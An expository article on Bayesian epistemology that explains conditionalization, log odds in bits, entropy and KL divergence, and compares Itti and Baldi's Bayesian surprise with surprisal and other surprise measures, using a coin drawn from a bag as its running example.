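# Bayesian surprise and convergence to the truth

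## How does evidence change a Bayesian's beliefs?

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of how strongly a person should believe things and how those beliefs should change with evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, a British clergyman whose essay on the subject was published in 1763, after his death. The theory gives precise meanings to two everyday ideas, surprise and learning the truth. The Bayesian surprise of an observation measures how much it changes a person's beliefs, so even a very improbable observation may have little Bayesian surprise. A person's beliefs converge to the truth if the person approaches certainty about what is true as evidence accumulates indefinitely.

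Bayesian surprise and convergence to the truth both require beliefs to be expressed as numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), and a hypothesis is any claim whose truth is in question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. The first is that credences should obey the laws of probability, so that the credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. A common argument for this norm uses bets. Somebody with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Buying both costs her $105 and returns $100 whether or not the claim is true, so she is certain to lose $5.

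The second norm, conditionalization, governs how credences should change. When a person learns something, she should reduce to 0 her credence in every possibility the evidence rules out, then multiply her remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. This preserves the ratios between the remaining credences, which is reasonable because the evidence is true in all the surviving possibilities. No human being meets the ideal these norms describe, which requires, among other things, certainty about every truth of logic.

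### A coin from a bag

Suppose a bag holds 1,000 coins. One has heads on both sides and the other 999 are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. An observer sees how it lands but can't inspect the coin.

Before the first toss she has three possibilities: the two-headed coin landing heads (credence 0.001), a fair coin landing heads (0.4995) and a fair coin landing tails (0.4995). When the coin lands heads, she sets her credence in the tails possibility to 0 and divides each of the two remaining credences by their total, 0.5005. Her credence that the coin is two-headed is now 0.001998, just under double its earlier value.

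Her credence before the toss is her prior and her credence after it is her posterior. Both words are relative to a piece of evidence, so the posterior after one toss serves as the prior for the next. Bayes' theorem goes from one to the other in a single step. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

where the upright bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, P(H | E) the posterior, and P(E | H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, is the likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls this last term an unfortunate choice that is now unavoidable, and it does trip people up, because the likelihood of a hypothesis is not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

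An observer who gives a coin a 0.001 probability of being two-headed and a 0.999 probability of being fair sees ten heads in a row. This run has probability 1 if the coin is two-headed and 1/1,024 if it is fair. The overall probability of the run is therefore 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001976, and the posterior for the two-headed coin is 0.001 / 0.001976, or about 0.506. The observer should still give the fair coin nearly an even chance, even though a fair coin would produce such a run less than once in a thousand tries.

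The bag supplies her prior here. Most questions have nothing comparable, and Bayesians disagree about how to choose a prior for them. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while others add further rules. This dispute is one reason it matters whether people who start from different priors end up with the same beliefs.

### Odds and bits

Much of the arithmetic disappears if one works with odds, which are the credence in a hypothesis divided by the credence in its negation. Write out Bayes' theorem once for H and once for not-H, divide the first equation by the second, and P(E) cancels:

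posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), one person in 200 has a disease, and a test comes back positive for 99% of the sick and 2% of the healthy. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50. This raises the odds from near 1 to 200 to near 1 to 4, so the patient is probably still healthy despite the strong evidence.

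For the coin, a head has probability 1 under one hypothesis and 1/2 under the other. The odds in favor of the first hypothesis start at 1 to 999, and each head doubles them.

| Heads in a row | Odds on the two-headed coin | Log odds (bits) | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | −9.96 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2 : 999 | −8.96 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 32 : 999 | −4.96 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1,024 : 999 | +0.04 | 0.506 |
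| 17 | 131,072 : 999 | +7.04 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 : 999 | +10.04 | 0.999 |

The third column is the base-2 logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so Bayes' theorem becomes posterior log odds = prior log odds + log of the likelihood ratio. The unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. Each head in the table provides one bit. The first head raises the credence by 0.001 and the tenth raises it by 0.167, from 0.339 to 0.506, but they are equally strong evidence.

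The same change in probability also takes more evidence near 0 or 1 than elsewhere on the scale. In an example from Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule*, going from a credence of 1 in 100 to 1 in a million takes about 13.3 bits of contrary evidence, while going from 11% to 10% takes about 0.15 bits, even though both are drops of about one percentage point.

Alan Turing used the method against enemy ciphers in the Second World War. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, Turing (2015) explained it with the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. One man in five dies of it, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or −2 bits. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. With frequencies Turing made up for the example, those facts multiply the odds by 8/3, 12/5 and 10. Together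 they multiply the odds by 64, which adds 6 bits and brings the total to +4 bits, or 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure. Turing counted in decibans, each about a third of a bit. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, his statistical assistant, Good (1979), estimated that the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can detect directly is about a deciban or half a deciban.

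Bits can be added like this only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. Among men who died of heart failure, sleeping on the ground floor must not make dying in bed more or less likely, and the same must hold among men who died of something else. Coin tosses meet the condition, since earlier tosses of either kind of coin don't affect later ones. But the tosses are not independent for someone who doesn't know which kind of coin she is watching. She gives the next toss a 0.5005 chance of heads at the start and a 0.753 chance after ten heads.

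The result also depends on which hypotheses are considered. Turing imagined three messages in a new cipher, each with V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. He guessed a prior of 1 in 5,000,000 that the cipher has a rule fixing those letters. If the letters were random, each message would match with probability 1/676, so three matches multiply the odds by 676 cubed, giving about 60 to 1 in favour of a rule. Turing warned that the argument is to some extent fallacious because it considers only a fixed rule or pure chance. The cipher might be a simple substitution in which VG stands for a common pair such as TH. The coin calculation has the same problem. If the bag might also contain a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, that coin needs a share of the prior, which changes the figures in the table.

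### Zero, one and Cromwell's rule

A single tail reduces the credence that the coin is two-headed to 0. A two-headed coin cannot land tails, so the likelihood ratio is 0 divided by 1/2, and any odds multiplied by 0 are 0. This holds whether the tail comes on the first toss or after twenty heads, when the credence has reached 0.999. Later heads cannot raise it again, because each head doubles the odds, and doubling 0 gives 0.

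By the same arithmetic, a credence of 0 stays at 0, and so a credence of 1 also never changes, since it leaves 0 for every rival. A second observer who is certain before any toss that the coin is fair will still be certain after a thousand heads in a row. If she sees something that her certainties make impossible, Bayes' theorem gives no answer, because P(E) is 0 and the formula divides by it. In log odds, credences of 0 and 1 are minus and plus infinity, and no finite number of bits can bring them to a finite value.

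A credence near 0 behaves quite differently. Somebody with an initial credence of one in a trillion starts at about −40 bits. Forty heads bring her to roughly even odds, and fifty bring her to a credence of 0.999. She differs from the first observer only in needing thirty more heads to reach the same credence.

This is why statisticians advise keeping probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. Dennis Lindley, a British statistician, called this advice Cromwell's rule, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Stat 131 Quiz 3* (2020). The name alludes to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

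The rule also applies to seeing a tail. An observer whose credence that the coin is two-headed drops to exactly 0 when she sees a tail is assuming that she never misreads a toss. Suppose instead that she misreads one toss in a thousand, whether it lands heads or tails. An apparent tail then has probability 0.001 if the coin is two-headed and 0.5 if it is fair, so it provides about 9 bits of evidence against the two-headed coin, a large but finite amount. If it comes after twenty heads, her credence falls from 0.999 to about 0.67, and further heads can raise it again. The running example ignores such errors to keep the numbers simple.

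Philosophers have a stricter version of the rule, called Regularity, which requires a credence greater than 0 in every logically consistent claim. It runs into trouble when the possibilities form a continuum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from never landing heads to always landing heads. Her credence that the bias lies in an interval equals the interval's length, so her credence that the coin is exactly fair is 0. Yet she hasn't ruled out a fair coin, and her opinions seem coherent. Some defenders of Regularity reply that the credence should be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Even without infinitesimals, she gives credence 0.02 to a bias between 0.49 and 0.51, and evidence can raise that credence like any other.

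### Entropy and KL divergence

Bits of evidence measure how strongly evidence supports or counts against a single hypothesis. Describing a whole set of credences, or comparing two sets, requires two further quantities.

The entropy of a set of probabilities measures how uncertain the outcome is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means "add up over all the possibilities". Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, showed that, up to the choice of unit, only this formula satisfies a few natural requirements, one being that uncertainty should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. Entropy is 0 only when one possibility has probability 1. With n possibilities it is largest, at log₂ n, when all are equally likely. The observer with the coin starts at 0.011 bits, because she is nearly sure it is fair. Ten heads take her to almost exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities.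 After twenty heads she is back at 0.011. Entropy registers how unsure she is and nothing about what she believes, so by this measure she has ended where she began, though she has changed her mind completely.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two sets of probabilities directly. For distributions P and Q over the same possibilities,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average number of bits by which each possibility is more probable under P than under Q, weighted by P's probabilities. Possibilities that are less probable under P count as negative numbers. The average is never negative, and it is 0 only when P and Q are the same. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it formally in 1951, though Strimmer Lab's *Relative entropy* reports that Good credits Turing with the first statistical application ten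 years earlier. Turing wanted to know in advance how much evidence a procedure would yield on average if a given hypothesis were true, and that average is a KL divergence.

Swapping P and Q generally changes the answer. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 7/8 of the time. Then

KL(P‖Q) = ½ log₂(4/7) + ½ log₂(4) ≈ −0.404 + 1 = 0.596 bits

KL(Q‖P) = ⅞ log₂(7/4) + ⅛ log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.706 − 0.25 = 0.456 bits

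The gap can be much wider. With a two-headed coin first and a fair coin second, the divergence is log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit, which is the evidence each toss supplies when the coin really is two-headed. With the fair coin first, the divergence is infinite, because a fair coin lands tails half the time and a single tail rules out the two-headed hypothesis. TU Berlin's *Relative Entropy (Kullback-Leibler Divergence)* gives the general convention that the divergence is infinite whenever the second distribution assigns probability 0 to an outcome that the first allows.

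For this reason KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, which would be the same in both directions. Cook (2017), in *Why is Kullback-Leibler divergence not a distance?*, regards the asymmetry as useful rather than as a defect. But anyone who uses KL divergence to compare beliefs before and after evidence has to decide which goes first. Bayesian surprise puts the posterior first, so the average is weighted by the observer's credences after seeing the evidence.

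## How is Bayesian surprise defined?

The definition comes from two computer scientists, Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, a 2005 paper on where people look when they watch videos. They measure the surprise of an observation by comparing what the observer believed before it with what she believes after it. If D is the data and H ranges over the hypotheses she is considering,

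Bayesian surprise = KL(posterior‖prior) = Σ P(H | D) log₂ [P(H | D) / P(H)]

The logarithm is the number of times the credence in a hypothesis has doubled, and the sum is the average of these numbers, weighted by the new credences. If the data change no credence, the surprise is 0. When the hypotheses form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.

Itti and Baldi complained that everyday language has no unit of surprise, so they proposed the "wow". One wow is a doubling of the credence in a single hypothesis, and is in effect a bit. In the earlier example, an observer draws a coin from the bag and sees ten heads. Her credence that the coin is two-headed rises from 0.001 to 0.506, a 506-fold increase, or 8.98 wows. Her credence that it is fair falls from 0.999 to 0.494, or −1.02 wows. Weighting these figures by her new credences, 0.506 and 0.494, and adding them gives a Bayesian surprise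 of about 4.045 bits.

Itti and Baldi compare the prior with the posterior for two reasons. First, surprise requires uncertainty, since an observer who could predict everything would never be surprised. Second, surprise is relative to the observer, because the same data may surprise one person and not another, or the same person at one time and not at another. Credences represent both the uncertainty and the observer's point of view, and data affect a Bayesian mainly by changing her credences.

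They chose KL divergence to measure the change partly because it doesn't depend on how the observer labels her hypotheses. She can describe a coin's bias by the probability of heads or by the odds. The odds scale stretches some ranges of bias and squeezes others, but the KL divergence between her two sets of credences is the same on both scales. An earlier version of the theory, Baldi's *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (2002), considers a simpler measure, the change in entropy, and rejects it because it can be positive or negative. By that measure, the observer of the coin would lose almost a bit of information after seeing ten heads and would learn nothing from seeing twenty.

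### Surprisal and television snow

The older measure of surprise depends only on how improbable the data were. The surprisal of an observation, also called Shannon surprise, is −log₂ P(D), so each halving of the probability adds one bit. Drawing a named card from a shuffled pack has a surprisal of 5.7 bits. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* points out that entropy is the surprisal an observer should expect on average, and that researchers also use "surprisal" loosely for other kinds of violated expectation.

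Baldi thought surprisal was a good measure of how hard a message is to transmit but a poor measure of what it means to the person receiving it. For example, the genetic sequence of the AIDS virus is about 10,000 letters long, with four possible letters at each position. Two people who consider all sequences equally likely would both assign it a surprisal of about 20,000 bits, even if one is a virologist with a dozen theories that the sequence could support or undermine and the other has none.

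His main example is "snow", the random flicker on a television without a signal. Snow may be the dullest thing a television can show, yet it has the highest surprisal, because nothing about one frame helps to predict the pixels of the next. Suppose a screen has 10,000 pixels, each black or white, and a viewer switching it on has credence 0.001 that she will get snow. If she does, every possible frame has probability 1/2^10,000. Suppose also that ordinary programmes practically never produce such a frame.

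The first frame of snow then has a surprisal of about 10,010 bits. It raises her credence in snow from 0.001 to nearly 1, which is a Bayesian surprise of about 10 bits. Baldi remarks that the start of snow might be a sign of a storm, an earthquake, a curious toddler or a military coup. The second frame differs from the first in thousands of pixels and has a surprisal of 10,000 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is practically 0 because she already believes that she is watching snow, and the new frame looks like snow.

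This result depends on what the viewer counts as a hypothesis. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a viewer who turns on the television expecting CNN and finds the BBC. She revises her beliefs a little. A viewer who knows no English and groups both channels as "channels I don't understand" hardly revises her beliefs at all, although she sees the same pixels.

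### How the two measures are related

A short calculation connects surprisal with Bayesian surprise. Dividing both sides of Bayes' theorem by P(H) gives P(H | D) / P(H) = P(D | H) / P(D). In logarithms, this becomes

log₂ [P(H | D) / P(H)] = −log₂ P(D) − [−log₂ P(D | H)]

On the right, −log₂ P(D) is the surprisal of the data, which is the same whichever hypothesis is in question. The bracket holds the surprisal the data would have for someone who knew that H was true. Averaging both sides over the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior credences, turns the left side into Bayesian surprise:

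Bayesian surprise = surprisal of D − Σ P(H | D) × [−log₂ P(D | H)]

The subtracted average is the part of the improbability unrelated to the observer's question, the noise that would remain if she knew which hypothesis was true. It accounts for 10,000 of the 10,010 bits in the first frame of snow. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses the same equation in a theory of curiosity and related emotions, where the average is "perceived uncertainty" and the total surprisal is a stimulus's potential to arouse.

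The coin can be worked through in the same way. Here are two possible results of ten tosses, in bits:

| Result | Surprisal | Posterior average of surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads | 8.9835 | 4.9382 | 4.0453 |
| One particular mixed sequence | 10.0014 | 10 | 0.0014 |

Ten heads have a surprisal of 0 if the coin is two-headed and 10 bits if it is fair. The observer now gives the fair coin a credence of 0.494, so the average surprisal is 4.94 bits. A mixed sequence, such as heads, tails, tails and then seven heads, is possible only with a fair coin, so the average is 10 bits. The mixed sequence was the less probable of the two results, but she learns from it only that the coin isn't two-headed, which she was already 99.9% sure of.

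Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the subtracted average can't be negative, and Bayesian surprise can't exceed surprisal. Data that produce 4 bits of Bayesian surprise must have had a prior probability of 1/16 or less. But improbable data don't always produce Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi describe an observation that is extremely improbable under both of two rival hypotheses. If its probability is one in a million under each, its surprisal is about 20 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is 0 because the likelihood ratio is 1. A program that looks for outliers would flag the observation, even though it doesn't help anyone decide between the hypotheses.

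The upper limit holds only for discrete data. A measurement on a continuous scale has a probability density instead of a probability, and densities can exceed 1. Suppose an observer thinks an object is equally likely to be anywhere along a one-metre rail, and she measures its position with an instrument whose error is uniform over a one-millimetre range. A reading near the middle has a density of 1 per metre, so the surprisal is 0 bits. Her Bayesian surprise is about 10 bits, because the reading narrows the position down a thousandfold. If she measures in millimetres, the surprisal is also about 10 bits, but the Bayesian surprise doesn't change.

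At the other extreme, the two measures are equal when every hypothesis either guarantees the data or rules them out, since the subtracted average is then 0. Zarcone and colleagues report an example from linguistics. If a listener's hypotheses are the complete utterances that a speaker might be producing, the surprisal of the next word equals the KL divergence between her credences before and after hearing it. If the television viewer similarly treated every possible frame as a separate hypothesis, her Bayesian surprise at each frame of snow would be 10,000 bits, and the puzzle would return. Bayesian surprise solves the puzzle only if the viewer's hypotheses are about what kind of thing is on the screen.

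Unlike Bayesian surprises, surprisals also add up over a sequence of observations. The surprisals of the ten heads, each calculated given the heads before it, total 8.98 bits, the same as for the whole run. If the observer updates after every toss, her ten Bayesian surprises total only 0.267 bits. If she instead learns of all ten heads at once, her Bayesian surprise is 4.045 bits, though she ends with the same credence. A figure for Bayesian surprise is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a single observation.

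### Which distribution comes first?

Baldi (2002) put the prior first in the relative entropy, but Itti and Baldi (2005) put the posterior first. In the abstract of *Of bits and wows*, Baldi and Itti (2010) describe surprise as the relative entropy "between the prior and posterior distributions", which fits either order. According to Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, the 2010 paper went back to putting the prior first. Both versions are called Bayesian surprise.

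With the prior first, the link to surprisal changes sign:

KL(prior‖posterior) = Σ P(H) × [−log₂ P(D | H)] − surprisal of D

With the prior first, the average uses the observer's credences from before she saw the data. For ten heads, the average is 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 bits. Subtracting the surprisal of 8.98 bits leaves about 1.01 bits, a quarter of the figure with the posterior first.

The two orders differ much more if the first toss lands tails. The observer gave tails a probability of 0.4995, so its surprisal is about 1 bit. It lowers her credence in the two-headed coin from 0.001 to 0. The surprise is 0.0014 bits with the posterior first, but infinite with the prior first, because the formula then divides 0.001 by 0. The prior-first surprise is infinite whenever data refute a hypothesis that had any credence, however small.

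Prior-first surprise stays finite if the observer never rules anything out completely, as real observers arguably never do. If she misreads one toss in a thousand, an apparent tail lowers her credence in the two-headed coin to about two in a million, and the surprise is only 0.0075 bits. But the measure is then very sensitive to how small the remaining credence is, which is usually the number an observer knows least about.

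Baldi wrote that the asymmetry doesn't matter in most cases and that one could remove it by combining the two orders. He is right about small changes of belief. If a credence moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the surprise is 0.00029 bits either way. For large changes, his own formulas imply that the order matters. Suppose an observer spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin and then sees 100 tosses, of which 50 are heads. Taking the tosses as one observation, the surprise is 2.3 bits with the posterior first and about 41 bits with the prior first. If the tosses stay evenly split, the posterior-first figure rises by roughly one bit each time the number of tosses quadruples, while the prior-first figure grows in proportion to the number of tosses, as Baldi showed. Her prior gave some credence to coins that almost always land heads, and the prior-first average keeps that original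 weight on them even as the evenly split tosses make them less and less probable.

Another reason to prefer the posterior first is that the Bayesian surprise an observer expects before seeing any data then equals the amount by which she expects the data to reduce her entropy. Information theorists call this quantity mutual information. The observer of the bag starts with an entropy of 0.0114 bits and expects to have 0.0020 bits left after ten tosses. The difference of 0.0094 bits is also her expected surprise, which averages a 0.2% chance of 4.045 bits and a 99.8% chance of 0.0014 bits. With the prior first, her expected surprise is infinite, since almost every sequence contains a tail.

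### Eighteen definitions of surprise

Researchers disagree about more than the order. Modirshanechi and colleagues collected ten measures of surprise from neuroscience, psychology and machine learning, and sorted them into four classes. Several of the measures have two versions, which differ in how they treat the possibility that the world has suddenly changed, for a total of 18.

| Class | What it measures | Examples |
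|---|---|---|
| Prediction surprise | How badly the observer's prediction failed | Surprisal, squared error |
| Change-point detection surprise | How strongly the observation suggests that the world has changed | Bayes Factor surprise |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | How far the observation conflicts with a belief, allowing for how firmly she held it | Confidence-corrected surprise |
| Information gain surprise | How much her beliefs or predictions changed | Bayesian surprise, postdictive surprise |

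They give the example of someone who trusts a forecast of sun, then opens the curtains and sees fresh snow. She may feel surprised because she expected sun, or because she now has to trust the forecast less. Surprisal measures the failed expectation, and Bayesian surprise measures the loss of trust.

Some of the 18 measures have different formulas but always rise and fall together, so no experiment can show which of them a brain signal or a reaction time tracks better. For instance, surprisal and 1 − P(D) rank all observations in the same order. Bayesian surprise, however, can't be calculated from surprisal alone, because it depends on the observer's credence in every hypothesis, while surprisal depends only on the probability she gave to what happened.

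Postdictive surprise, which Kolossa and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the measure most similar to Bayesian surprise. It compares the observer's predictions before and after the data, whereas Bayesian surprise compares her credences in hypotheses. After ten heads, the observer has changed her mind a great deal about the coin, but her probability for heads on the next toss has risen only from 0.5005 to 0.753. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the earlier distribution first in both measures, which makes her postdictive surprise 0.21 bits and her Bayesian surprise 1.01 bits. If she instead sees a single tail, her prior-first Bayesian surprise is infinite, but her postdictive surprise is less than a millionth of a bit because her forecast for the next toss barely changes.

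Faraji and colleagues proposed confidence-corrected surprise in 2018, arguing that a failed expectation should be more surprising to someone who held it firmly. They compare the observer's prior credences with those of an imaginary newcomer who starts with equal credence in every hypothesis and sees only the new data. A newcomer who sees ten heads reaches a credence of 0.999 in the two-headed coin. The KL divergence of the observer's prior from the newcomer's posterior is 9.98 bits if the observer was 99.9% sure that the coin was fair, and 4.00 bits if she was undecided between the two. In a world that doesn't change, this measure equals surprisal plus prior-first Bayesian surprise plus the observer's confidence (the negative entropy of her prior), minus a quantity that depends only on the data.

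### Is it the only consistent definition?

Itti and Baldi describe their definition as "the only consistent formulation under minimal axiomatic assumptions". The existence of 17 other definitions doesn't refute this claim, since the others might all be inconsistent, but Itti and Baldi's argument establishes much less. They start from the view that Bayesian probability is the only consistent way to reason about uncertainty, and infer that a definition of surprise must use probabilities and involve both the prior and the posterior. They then write that KL divergence is the best way to compare the two, citing its "well-known theoretical advantages".

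Even if we accept the view about probability, there are alternatives at each later step. Surprisal is also Bayesian, because P(D) is an average over the observer's hypotheses, weighted by her prior. We can exclude it only if we have already decided that surprise is a change of belief. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, describe surprise as a mismatch between what somebody expected and what she observed. They point out that Bayesian surprise results from learning and is available only after the observer has updated her beliefs, whereas in many theories surprise comes before learning and drives it. Modirshanechi and colleagues also think that measures of failed prediction are closer to the dictionary meaning of "surprise", at least if "unexpected" means "improbable".

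Even if surprise is a change of belief, the choice of KL divergence still needs an argument. Itti and Baldi name only one property, that the measure does not depend on how the observer labels her hypotheses, and many other measures share it, including KL divergence with the prior and posterior swapped. In his 2002 paper, Baldi starts with an unspecified distance between prior and posterior and only then chooses KL divergence. Shannon derived the formula for entropy from a few requirements, but Itti and Baldi's paper contains no similar proof for KL divergence.

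The choice of measure affects which changes in credence count as more surprising. Total variation distance, a common alternative, is the largest change in the probability of any claim about the hypotheses, and it also ignores labels. With two hypotheses, it is the change in either credence. Suppose one observer's credence in a hypothesis rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and another's rises from 0.4 to 0.6. By total variation, the second observer has the bigger surprise, 0.2 against 0.099. By KL divergence with the posterior first, the first observer does, with 0.53 bits against 0.12. Both measures are coherent, and both are 0 when nothing changes. The laws of probability don't determine whether a hundredfold increase in a tiny credence should count for more than a shift of twenty percentage points in the middle of the scale.

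## Why is surprise largest when a belief moves from near zero to near one?

A single hypothesis and its negation are enough to show how Bayesian surprise behaves. If the hypothesis had credence p before the evidence and has credence q after it, its negation went from 1 − p to 1 − q, and the general formula has only two terms:

S = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Suppose the observer who drew a coin from the bag examines it and finds heads on both sides. Her credence that the coin is two-headed goes from 0.001 to 1. As q approaches 1, the first term approaches log₂(1/p). The second approaches 0, because the factor 1 − q shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. Her surprise is therefore log₂(1/0.001), or 9.97 bits. If she had found that the coin was fair, her surprise would have been log₂(1/0.999), or 0.0014 bits.

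The value of log₂(1/p) has no upper limit, because each halving of the prior p adds one bit. A hypothesis that starts at one in a million yields 19.9 bits if it proves true, and one that starts at one in a trillion yields 39.9.

A belief that starts near 0 but stops short of certainty produces less. When p is small, the formula is close to

S ≈ q log₂(1/p) − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the new credences. The observer gets a fraction q of the full amount, minus the uncertainty she still has. If she only reaches 0.5, she gets half of 9.97 bits minus 1 bit, which is 3.98. Here are four moves, with the KL divergence taken in both orders:

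| Change in credence | Posterior first (bits) | Prior first (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 to 0.999 | 0.99 | 3.98 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last row is a tenfold increase in credence, but the hypothesis remains so improbable that the increase gets hardly any weight.

Surprise also builds up faster the further a belief has already moved. As q increases, S grows at a rate equal to the new log odds minus the old log odds, which is the total evidence so far. Another percentage point of credence adds about 0.1 bits for an observer who started at 0.001 and has reached 0.5, but only about 0.006 bits for one who started at 0.5 and has reached 0.6. If a person keeps all her credences between 0.001 and 0.999, no single change can produce more surprise than the 9.94 bits in the first row.

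### Leaving an extreme and arriving at one

Reversing the order of the arguments in the KL divergence swaps the second and third figures in the table. Surprise is high when a belief moves away from an extreme (near zero or one) if the posterior comes first, and when it moves to an extreme if the prior comes first. A move from 0.001 to 0.999 does both, so its surprise is the same in either order.

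When a belief falls from near 1 to near 0, its negation rises from near 0 to near 1, so the two changes are the same event. If the observer's credence in the two-headed coin rises from 0.001 to 0.999, her credence in a fair coin falls from 0.999 to 0.001. Replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q only exchanges the two terms of the formula, so the surprise is 9.94 bits for either hypothesis. When the posterior is the first argument of the divergence, practically all of the surprise comes from the hypothesis that rose, because the term for the one that fell is weighted by only 0.001.

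With more than two hypotheses, surprise also depends on where the lost credence goes. Suppose a detective is 99.9% sure that the butler did it and divides the other 0.1% equally among ten guests. An alibi that rules out the butler without pointing to any particular guest produces 9.97 bits of surprise. If the evidence also proves that one guest did it, that guest's probability rises from 0.0001 to 1 and the surprise is 13.29 bits. The two-hypothesis formula, applied to the butler's guilt alone, gives 9.97 bits in both cases, so it leaves out the extra 3.3 bits.

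### One leap or many steps

The figure of 9.94 bits also depends on the belief moving all at once. If it moves from 0.001 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to 0.999, the two surprises total 4.97 bits, exactly half as much. Smaller steps reduce the total further, as they did with the ten heads. An observer who reaches 0.999 through twenty heads, updating after each one, has a total surprise of 0.50 bits, with no more than 0.09 from any single toss.

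Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, point out that a sudden jump in credence counts for more than a gradual series of small steps, whether measured by squared changes in credence or by KL divergence. They use such measures to test whether people change their minds as a Bayesian would.

Averaged over all possible results, however, the total surprise is the same whether the observer hears the results together or separately. If she hears them separately, part of this average comes from false alarms. For example, nine heads in a row raise her credence in the two-headed coin to 0.339, and a tail on the tenth toss then reduces it to 0, which produces 0.60 bits of surprise. If she had heard those ten results together, they would hardly have surprised her.

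### Would another measure agree?

Two other ways to measure surprise are the square of the change in credence, which can't exceed 1, and the change in log odds, which has no limit.

| Change in credence | Squared change | Change in log odds (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.996 | 19.93 | 9.94 |
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.249 | 9.96 | 3.98 |
| 0.5 to 0.999 | 0.249 | 9.96 | 0.99 |
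| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.640 | 6.34 | 2.54 |
| 0.99 to 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 6.66 | 0.01 |

The full reversal ranks first in every column, but the measures rank nearly all the other moves differently. By squared change, going from 0.1 to 0.9 is a much bigger surprise than going from 0.001 to 0.5, while Bayesian surprise is larger for the second move. The change in log odds can be large even when a belief stays near one extreme, and it is larger for a move from 0.99 to 0.9999 than for one from 0.1 to 0.9. That suits a measure of evidence, but it is odd in a measure of surprise, because someone who was already 99% sure has hardly changed her mind.

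If we add the two orders of KL divergence together, as Baldi suggested, the sum is the change in credence multiplied by the change in log odds. For the move from 0.001 to 0.999, that is 0.998 × 19.93, or 19.89 bits. For the move from 0.99 to 0.9999, it is 0.0099 × 6.66, or 0.07 bits. The sum is large only when the evidence is strong and the credence also moves a long way.

One way to choose between the measures is to consider how much the news is worth to someone making a decision, as the economists Frankel and Kamenica (2019) do in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the coin is two-headed. An observer with credence 0.001 will pay at most a tenth of a cent for it, and once her credence is 0.999 she will pay up to 99.9 cents. If the ticket costs 30 cents, the news leads her to buy it, and by her new credence the news is worth 69.9 cents to her. If the ticket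 costs 99.95 cents, the news is worth nothing to her, because she would refuse the ticket either way.

Suppose there are many such tickets at different prices, and we add up what the news is worth across all of them. If there are equally many at every price, the total is proportional to the squared change in credence. To get posterior-first KL divergence, there must be more tickets near the two ends of the price range, with a density of 1/[r(1 − r)] at price r. Tickets at a tenth of a cent are then about 250 times as common as tickets at 50 cents. In the reversal from 0.001 to 0.999, tickets that cost between a tenth of a cent and one cent account for 3.3 of the 9.94 bits, slightly more than all the tickets between 10 and 90 cents. Bayesian surprise is so large here mainly because the observer would have turned down some very cheap tickets that she now thinks are almost certain to pay.

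The density 1/[r(1 − r)] is never less than 4, so Bayesian surprise in bits is at least 2.9 times the squared change. Painsky and Wornell (2020), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, proved a similar limit for every measure that comes from a smooth, convex scoring rule under which honest forecasts do best. A change of belief with very little Bayesian surprise is therefore small by all of these measures. But a change can be small by one of these measures and still have a large Bayesian surprise. For example, a rise from one in a billion to 0.1 has a squared change of only 0.01 but a Bayesian surprise of 2.5 bits.

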